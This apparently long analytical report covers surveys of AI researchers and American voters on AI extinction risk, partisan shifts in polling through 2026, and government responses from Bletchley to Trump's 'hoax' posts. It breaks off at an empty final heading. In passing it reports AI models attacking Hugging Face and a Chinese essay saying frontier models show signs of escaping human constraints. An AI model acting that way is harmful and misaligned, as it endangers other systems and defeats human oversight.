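Two much larger surveys appear to contradict each other. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Of the 1,321 who got one version of the question, half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5% or more, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that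 only 3% of AI researchers gave existential risk as their greatest worry. That survey's 4,260 participants answered in the summer of 2024.

Both results can be true, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about fake news, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to name the one thing that worried them most, then sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories. The largest category, malicious use, had only 10.6%. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk (3.4%), these come to as much as 12%, so the ranking depends heavily on how the researchers defined the categories.

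One of the team described the result in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose title continues "Our survey suggests not". But researchers can be concerned about an existential threat without it being their greatest worry. Oren Etzioni's headline about his 2016 poll went beyond the poll's question in the same way.

People on each side also object to the other's questions. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as if they could see the future and hides their other concerns. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he refused to take part in the 2023 survey because many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In its defence, AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that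 it asked the question in four ways, with a median answer of 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth.

Changing a survey's wording cannot correct for who chose to answer. About 20,000 people received the 2023 survey, and roughly 14% replied. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who began their survey, but the answers they analysed came from 4.3% of those they invited. Half the respondents to the 2023 survey gave 5% or more, but if such researchers were twice as likely as others to answer, they would make up only a third of the field. Dietterich's refusal shows how this could happen, though nobody knows how common such refusals were.

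Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. When people at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered nearly the same question, their median was about 50%, ten times that of the researchers. Some of the difference may come from the two years of AI progress in between, but people who go to such an event are usually already interested in the danger.

### Employers, professions and politics

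People in industry sound less worried about AI than academics do, the opposite of what we would expect if companies spread alarm because it sells. Koçak and colleagues found that technical staff from industry had about 55% lower odds than academics of reaching a pessimistic conclusion instead of a neutral one, and industry leaders about 43% lower odds. These figures cover every kind of AI risk, including job losses and bias. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much, and in Field's survey people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated.

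This could be because companies benefit when people are less worried about AI, or because worried people, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, leave and others like them are reluctant to join. People at companies might also know something reassuring that academics don't. The same three explanations apply in reverse to safety researchers, whose funding depends on the danger being taken seriously, but who may have chosen the work because they were already worried. Separating these explanations would require questioning the same people before and after they changed jobs. Field questioned people only once, as did O'Donovan and colleagues.

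Working for a company seems to make only a modest difference to experts' opinions. In Field's survey, the gap between academics and people in industry was about a quarter of a standard deviation, so opinions varied far more within each group than between them. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train AI on text and images, a question in which companies have an obvious interest. Among academics, 47% said yes, compared with 43% of researchers in industry.

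Professional habits may matter more than pay. Field borrows a distinction between engineers, who reason from the faults of existing systems, and philosophers, who are willing to reason about very advanced systems that nobody has built. An engineer who has spent years watching AI fail at simple tasks may find it hard to take superintelligence seriously. This doubt is a product of social influence, but also of experience, so the social influence is no reason to ignore what the engineer says.

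Experts' worries are also related to their forecasts. Among researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group worried more about hype (10% compared with 2%). This fits the podcast study, in which forecasts were a major source of disagreement.

O'Donovan and colleagues did not compare their participants by political ideology, but they describe a survey by Luye Bao and two co-authors that measured it among 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%. Bao and colleagues grouped the scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits overall, so the groups cannot show whether ideology affects beliefs about extinction. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, which does not look like a profession divided into two political camps.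 In an earlier analysis, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) found that AI scientists saw about as much risk in AI as the public did, but more benefit.

A better test would record researchers' politics, risk estimates and opinions of the usual remedies, and would vary who gives the warning. If conservatives and progressives with the same forecasts gave different risk estimates, or if estimates changed depending on who gave the warning, that would be evidence of political influence.

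## Has public opinion on AI risk divided along party lines?

Americans have begun to divide by party over AI. Republicans were more concerned about it than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, but by September 2026 Democrats were more concerned. The gap is still much smaller than the one on climate change, which was 53 points in Gallup's 2021 poll. Most people in both parties think AI is developing too fast, and majorities of both Trump and Harris voters see at least a moderate chance that it could destroy humanity.

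### Four kinds of question

Polls about AI may measure general concern, belief in a catastrophe, support for regulation, or trust in the people in charge, and a person can hold one of these attitudes without the others. For example, someone who is sure that AI will never escape human control may still dread losing a job to it, and someone who fears extinction may think the government would only make things worse.

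The longest series of polls measures general concern. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) compares the parties' answers. People who choose "more concerned" may be thinking of faked videos or electricity bills, and so may the many who called AI's risks "very serious" in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Questions about whether AI is moving too fast are just as broad. YouGov (2026) asked one in May, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the answers to a similar one asked in September by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated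 Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago.

Fewer pollsters ask about catastrophe. According to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), YouGov asked voters in August 2023 whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September 2026 that asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could answer yes to the first question but would probably not call the chance "moderate" in answer to the second.

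The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, and ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports the answers by party. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked in *Americans and AI 2026* how much confidence people had in the government to regulate AI and in companies to develop it responsibly.

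The table shows the share of each party that gave the answer described. For the Politico poll, it compares people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with those who voted for Donald Trump.

| Poll | Sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, November 2021 | 10,260 adults | More concerned than excited | 31% | about 46% | R +15 |
| Pew, July–August 2023 | 11,201 adults | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | R +13 |
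| YouGov, August 2023 | Registered voters | AI could someday threaten human existence | 75% | 78% | R +3 |
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 adults | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 54% | 70% | R +16 |
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 adults | Little or no confidence in companies | 59% | 60% | R +1 |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | D +1 |
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 74% | 61% | D +13 |
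| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Little or no confidence in companies | 65% | 53% | D +12 |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | D +24 |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | Adult citizens | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | D +9 |
| Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% | D +10 |
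| Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | D +14 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | Adult citizens | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | D +24 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | D +22 |

The Annenberg result shows that majorities in both parties can easily be mistaken for agreement between them. The ScienceBlog article says the usual partisan gap "shrinks to almost nothing" on AI regulation, but the figures it gives for the two parties, 77% and 53%, are 24 points apart. It compares AI with gaps of up to 76 points on other issues, but those gaps come from a different question, about whether Harris would have handled each issue better than Trump. On that question, the gap for AI was 65 points, the smallest of any issue but still large.

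People who answer "too little" are also partly judging whoever is in office. A question about a specific rule avoids some of that. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favours stronger regulation, asked about a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. According to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported it, a gap half as wide as Annenberg's.

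### How the parties changed places

Between 2021 and 2023, concern about AI rose by about 15 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans. ChatGPT appeared in those years, and the best-known warnings of extinction followed. A similar rise in both parties is what we would expect if people were responding to the same news. (Pew did ask the question a little differently in 2021, when it began by explaining that AI programs learn tasks such as recognising speech.)

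The national figure hardly moved after 2023. It was 52% that year, then 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52% again (Pew Research Center, 2026). But between 2023 and 2025, concern fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 5 among Democrats, which left the two level. That is the latest party comparison on this question, because Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* breaks down the June 2026 answers by age and not by party.

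Confidence in the government changed more. In 2024, under President Biden, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt that the government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, Democrats were 13 points more likely to doubt it. The reversal probably happened quickly. Anderson and Bishop report that by March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well. Democrats trusted the European Union more than the United States. People tend to trust a government run by their own party, so these changes don't show that anyone had changed their mind about AI itself.

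The change in attitudes to companies is harder to explain that way, since the companies did not change hands. Republicans and Democrats were equally doubtful about the companies in 2024 but 12 points apart in 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar shift in the Axios Harris poll, which ranks companies by reputation. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also became more popular with Republicans relative to Democrats.

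Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The small gap would be expected if people take their opinion of AI companies partly from the president. But this is only one company, and the poll had not included it before, so nobody can tell whether the dispute changed its score.

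### Did party leaders cause the change?

If elite cues caused the change, it should have come after them. Trump gave two obvious cues: a friendlier policy towards AI companies from January 2025, and his posts of 14 September 2026 calling the fear of AI a hoax.

Much of the change came before the second signal. By June 2025 the parties were equally concerned about AI in general, and by early 2026 Democrats were already more doubtful about companies and more supportive of regulation. These shifts are consistent with a reaction to the change of administration. However, Pew's party figures on general concern have a gap between the summer of 2023 and June 2025, so Republicans may have started to become less concerned well before Trump won the 2024 election.

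The answers to the two questions about speed are the best evidence that the September posts had an effect. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In late September, AP-NORC found 76% and 54%. The share was almost the same among Democrats but 14 points lower among Republicans, as we would expect if Republicans were following Trump.

But the two results came from different pollsters, who may have differed in how they worded the question or counted independents who lean towards a party. The samples are also small once divided by party. If each of the four figures has a margin of error of about 5 points, the 13-point growth in the gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. The gap probably grew, but it could have grown by as little as 3 points or as much as 23.

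If Republicans did become less worried in September, they may have been reacting against Democratic politicians, who were calling on Congress to act at the same time, rather than copying Trump. Merkley and Stecula argue that Republican voters reacted against Democratic politicians in this way on climate change. It would take an experiment to find out whose statements influenced Republicans on AI.

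Other answers in the AP-NORC poll suggest that party leaders have limited influence on this subject, since people who don't trust their party on an issue have less reason to take their opinions from it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of the people in each party thought their own party was better at handling AI, and roughly three in ten trusted neither. Among all adults, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans more and 39% neither. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

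About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, also said that keeping AI under human control should be an important priority for the government. They said this two weeks after Trump's posts, so he had not persuaded most Republicans that the subject was silly. The result is weaker evidence that Republicans expect AI to escape control, because people can want the government to prevent a danger they consider remote.

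### Accepting the hazard but not the pause

In the Politico poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, but only 44% wanted to pause its development. Even if everyone who wanted a pause also saw the danger, 16% of Trump voters saw the danger but did not favour a pause. They make up more than a quarter of the Trump voters who saw the danger. By the same calculation, at least a sixth of the Harris voters who saw the danger did not favour a pause.

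These people accept the danger even though they dislike the idea of a pause, which is the opposite of what solution aversion predicts. Trump voters were 10 points less likely than Harris voters to see the danger, and dislike of a pause may still lead some of them to doubt it, though a single poll cannot show how many.

Competition with China seems to be one reason for the disagreement about remedies. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that 63% of people saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity but were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind. Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead. In the AP-NORC poll, too, Republicans put more weight than Democrats on competing with China and on economic growth, and less on limiting environmental harm.

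In the Politico poll, the 17% of Americans who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters. Suspicion of the companies' motives does not account for most of the doubt about a pause, since only 26% thought that AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt.

### The publicity of September 2026

Public attention to AI risk jumped that month. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and within days Amodei published his call for a slowdown, which Musk and Altman endorsed. Most of this news reached people of both parties, so it could explain a rise in worry but not, by itself, a wider gap. It could have widened the gap if Republicans and Democrats heard different accounts. Politico published its poll results on 16 September, two days after Trump's posts, so at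 least some of the interviews probably took place before them. In that poll, Harris voters were already 10 points more likely than Trump voters to see AI as a danger to humanity.

Attention rose more clearly than worry did. In August 2023, before Landymore's headline that most Americans are "now" terrified, about three-quarters of voters in both parties had already told YouGov that AI could someday threaten human existence. In February 2026, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in late September 64% told AP-NORC much the same. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it. However, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people were worried about the speed of AI in Pew's October survey of 5,273 adults. Some of the increase may therefore be real, but worry was already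 too high to rise dramatically.

### Jobs, data centres and age

People can also become worried about AI for reasons unrelated to politicians. In Annenberg's survey, 50% of employed Democrats were worried about losing their job or working hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. The gap may partly reflect the kinds of jobs they hold. If Democrats hold more of the office jobs that AI can now do, they have more reason to worry than Republicans do, and more than they had in 2021, when AI could do little of that work. Nationally, the share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

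Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, are another possible cause. Nearly half of the people in Annenberg's survey opposed building one in their area, and 21% were in favour. Park found that more people expected AI to harm the environment than before, mainly because of young adults. Since Democrats care more about limiting this harm, news about data centres could widen the party gap on "AI risks" without changing anyone's view of extinction. The gap might not widen everywhere, because rural Republicans may object just as strongly to a data centre near them.

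Age probably explains little of the gap, although young adults lean Democratic and have become more worried. The share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. If this group made up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans, a 16-point rise among them, with no change among older adults, would raise concern by 4 points among Democrats and 2.4 points among Republicans, widening the gap by less than 2 points.

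Concerns about jobs and data centres better explain the 24-point partisan gap on YouGov's question about "very serious" risks than the 10-point gap on Politico's question about destroying humanity. They do not explain why the two parties' opinions of OpenAI moved apart by 11 points in two years. The AI companies' closeness to the Trump administration explains that more easily.

### Values and party

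Cultural values influence what Americans think of AI, but they did not determine in advance which party would worry more. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked 3,524 American adults, and 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree, about six uses of AI. Individualism, egalitarianism, a general dislike of risk and scepticism about technology all helped predict people's attitudes. People who expected more benefit from AI were more willing to see it used, but no less willing to see it regulated.

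Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, although cultural cognition should have made them less concerned because they tend to admire business more. Kahan could reply that views on AI had not yet become a sign of group loyalty. Many Republicans also distrusted technology companies then because they thought the companies were biased against conservatives. Either way, people's basic values change slowly, so something else must have changed for the parties to swap places within about three years. The companies' relations with the government are a plausible candidate.

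### Messages and messengers

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined which warnings about AI appeal to people, a separate question from who gives them. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, so each person saw each message about three times.

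Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is the wrong theme for getting the public to act. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger nobody has experienced, but their test did not measure any of these causes.

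All four authors work for organisations with a stake in public campaigns or policy, and the paper's stated aim is to build public demand for AI regulation, which is a reason to check how they interpret the data. It is less of a reason to suspect that they wanted the extinction messages to fail, since they say such warnings moved them to act.

A more important limit is that the method ranks messages against one another without measuring how many people each one persuades, so a message that comes last could still persuade most people who read it. Picking the more compelling sentence is also much easier than signing a petition. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can pull down a theme's average, as happened with mental health, where a line about AI being a good therapist did very badly. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes, although the abstract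 says it came last in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. This suggests that a warning about AI-made weapons might divide the parties differently from one about jobs. But none of the messages named a speaker, so the study did not test the effect of elite cues. Researchers could do so by showing people the same warning attributed to a Republican senator, a Democratic senator, Amodei or nobody. If Republicans believed it less when it came from the Democrat than when it had no named speaker, that would be direct evidence of the backlash that Merkley and Stecula describe.

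### Europe

Worry about AI does not depend on American party politics. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues' campaign surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. About 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships, and 57% about its effect on jobs. While 33% thought AI developers had the public's interests in mind, 42% thought they did not. But respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

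The survey did find that opinion divided by income and gender, with men and people with higher incomes more optimistic about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is because better-off people trust institutions more and see AI as part of a system that works for them. If so, AI could set people who trust institutions against those who don't, and both groups include left-wing and right-wing voters.

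Europeans may also worry less about some effects of AI because of their laws. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that European workers generally have stronger legal protection than American workers. They cite a 2025 European Union survey in which over 60% of people viewed AI and robots at work positively, although 84% wanted them carefully managed.

None of these European figures compares supporters of different parties over time. That comparison would be useful in a country whose main parties take similar positions on AI. If a gap like the American one opened there, cues from party leaders would be an unlikely cause, and differences in people's jobs or trust in technology companies would be a better explanation.

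## Did political dismissal change what governments did about AI risk?

Governments took warnings about AI seriously in 2023, but by 2025 several of them had drawn back. Political dismissal does not seem to explain most of this retreat, because most of the officials who drew back objected to the burden of regulation, and some plainly accepted that AI was dangerous. Donald Trump's posts of September 2026, in which he called the danger a hoax, were a much clearer case of dismissal. But he had opposed strict rules since January 2025, and he still opposed them after he softened his language about the danger.

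### Warnings that governments accepted

On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence extinction statement to the European Parliament. In the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023), she introduced it as a warning from hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts, and added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated. Her first reason for heeding the warning was who it came from, which is reasonable for a politician who cannot check the argument.

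Von der Leyen also proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one that reviews climate science for governments. But the extinction statement did not prompt the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years earlier, in April 2021. Negotiators later added duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, but ChatGPT had come out by then and might have led them to do so even without the statement.

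In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through either misuse or a failure to control them. Their reason was that nobody fully understands what these models can do. They did not promise to restrict anything.

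The summit's host, British prime minister Rishi Sunak, produced more concrete results. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) spoke of the risk of "even losing control of AI completely". He announced that Britain and the United States would each set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and that Yoshua Bengio would lead an international scientific report. Sunak was a Conservative and von der Leyen is from the centre-right, so the early response was not a left-wing project.

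### California's vetoed bill

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of very large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled and would have faced a form of liability. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

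In the veto message, Newsom (2024) disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, without an empirical analysis of which systems were dangerous. Smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous, Newsom argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and that it might hold back innovation. Newsom did not criticise the bill's supporters.

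Some critics found Newsom's reasons for the veto unconvincing. Zvi Mowshowitz argued on the blog thezvi that rules must apply while developers are building a system, because nobody can enforce limits on what users do with it later. Newsom's reasons also conflict with each other, since a bill that covered smaller models too would have been harder on innovation. This conflict raises the possibility of another motive. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes staunch resistance from Silicon Valley, and the veto message mentions that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

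But Newsom's later conduct fits the message. In September 2025, after consulting a group of experts, he signed a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This is what one would expect from a governor who believed in the hazard but disliked the first remedy, though it would also suit one who wanted to please the companies without appearing to do nothing.

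### Paris, London and Washington in 2025

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the best in the world, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers.

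None of these is a claim about how dangerous AI is. Vance conceded that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", as Hodges (2025) noted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. He did discount calls for safety rules from dominant companies, suggesting that people should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company, which is a fair question to ask about a rule.

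The United States also did not sign a joint statement that more than 60 countries signed at the summit, the Associated Press (2025) reported. The statement was more concerned with matters such as access to AI than with catastrophe, so not signing it was hardly a rejection of warnings about catastrophe. Britain did not sign either, partly because it thought the text contained too little about national security.

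Three days after Vance's speech, Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, kept the warnings about catastrophe, though Fortune (2025) wrote that he had struck "a very similar note" to Vance. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would study chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. He also cited Bengio's report on the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves".

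The institute instead stopped focusing on bias and freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes one critic, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In this case, a government that wanted to sound less worried about AI kept its focus on extreme harms while dropping a present one.

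Vance's speech can explain only part of the British change. Three days later, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic along with the new name. Ministers could have changed the name in that time, but the team and the agreement must have taken longer to arrange. The wish to stay on good terms with Washington may still have made it easier to drop the subject of bias, which the Trump administration associated with censorship.

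The American change was more hostile. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". With this complaint he accused earlier officials of using safety as a pretext, without addressing any evidence about AI.

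The new centre kept much of the old institute's work, including tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples do not include loss of control. The word "demonstrable" suggests a demand for evidence, which puts any hazard that nobody can demonstrate until it happens at a disadvantage. Hostility to the previous administration may therefore have affected which dangers the government looked for. However, the statement lists only examples and gives no reason for omitting loss of control.

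### The "hoax" and what surrounded it

By the summer of 2026 the Trump administration had become a little more cautious about AI. On 2 June it issued an executive order on AI security that asks companies to let the government examine advanced models about a month before release, and on 6 June it issued a national security memorandum. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) contrasts both with the freedom the administration had previously given companies.

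Trump's posts of 14 September seemed to contradict this. According to Basu, he called the fear of AI a hoax, listing it with the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. That day he also told a technology conference by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Yet he boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and ABC News notes that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Trump may have dismissed the idea of an AI takeover while believing in other dangers, such as cyberattacks, so the posts and the policy could have concerned different risks.

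Many Republicans would not repeat the claim that AI risk was a "hoax". Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. Senator Thom Tillis said that anyone who told the president it was a hoax should look at what Anthropic and others had seen. Senator John Kennedy worried that AI could become like "an independent species". Senator Kevin Cramer instead objected that Trump's stance was "the least popular position in America".

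House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by saying that 49 days before an election "a catastrophe is created" and the media get excited, and that Trump was only denying that everyone would be dead in ten years. Other Republicans thought the companies were after money, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). About a dozen of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, or about one in twenty, disagreed with Trump publicly. The rest may have agreed with him or preferred not to say.

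At the end of September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. On 4 October he created a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after "super intelligence", his new name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and other members come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It is to consult consumers and religious organisations as well as companies. The purpose Trump gave is to keep America ahead and protect the interests of all Americans, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and does not mention loss of control.

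Trump's tone changed again in November. He said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). In the same speech he accepted that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management.

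### The reasons side by side

The table sorts the main reasons officials gave for or against acting. A dash means the statement contained no prominent reason of that kind.

| Decision or statement | Evidence | Source | Allies | Policy costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen's speech, 2023 | AI is moving faster than expected | Many experts signed the warning | – | – |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Nobody fully understands the models | – | – | Rules should leave room for innovation |
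| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | The threshold lacks an empirical basis | – | – | False security, less innovation |
| Vance in Paris, 2025 | – | Dominant companies may want rules for their own benefit | – | Regulation could cripple the industry |
| Renaming of the UK institute, 2025 | Dangerous capabilities are growing | – | – | Safety work should help growth |
| Change to the US institute, 2025 | Tests should cover "demonstrable" risks | Earlier officials used safety as a pretext | – | Rules limit innovators |
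| Trump's posts, September 2026 | – | Executives' motives make no sense | Democrats and climate campaigners | China would overtake the United States |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | – | – | – | America must keep its lead |
| Trump's remarks, November 2026 | AI has "bad elements" | – | – | The United States could fall behind China |

Policy costs appear in every row but the first. Attacks on a source or its allies appear only in the rows about the American federal government, and only the September 2026 posts used such attacks to deny a hazard outright.

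### Four rival explanations

Trump cited competition with China to justify his position in September and again in November. His December 2025 order against state AI laws also describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy" (Federal Register, 2025). This competition probably explains why he opposed strict rules throughout, but it cannot explain why he was more cautious in June than in September, because the US was competing with China in both months. Nor does it explain the veto in California, since Newsom's message does not mention China.

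Every government that scaled back action on AI risk mentioned growth or innovation. Growth is therefore a likely cause, but this is hard to test because no official would say that growth did not matter. In Trump's case, growth cannot be separated from the race with China because the same data centres serve both.

The best evidence of what company lobbying achieved is Trump's June executive order. An earlier draft asked for access to models 90 days before release. The administration dropped that draft after companies complained of overregulation, and two weeks later Trump signed a version that asked for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Comparing the two versions shows roughly what the lobbying achieved. Other evidence is weaker. For example, Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Vance's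 speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift", but the piece came three weeks after the speech, so it shows only that business liked it.

Money may also influence politicians who never hear from a lobbyist. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) reported before the midterms that neither party would confront the AI industry, which spends heavily to defeat candidates who want regulation.

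Someone who honestly doubts the hazard for lack of evidence should worry more as evidence accumulates. The June 2026 order, which responded to fears of AI-enabled cyberattacks, fits that pattern, but Trump's posts do not, because they came two months after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Newsom's doubts were mostly about how to choose which models to regulate, and the milder 2025 law suggests they were sincere.

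### China

China has the same reasons as the United States to want growth and to win the AI race. Yet in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

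A government in an AI race can therefore admit that AI is dangerous and keep building it. This suggests that competition explains Trump's reluctance to regulate better than it explains the word "hoax".

The essay's source is a reason for some skepticism. If the United States leads in AI, as Trump says, China would gain from a slowdown in both countries, so it has a reason to sound alarmed whether or not it is. Party journals also publish essays that never become policy. China's foreign ministry had complained of "fear-mongering" only two months earlier, when Americans were calling for a slowdown.

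### The complaint that governments listened too much

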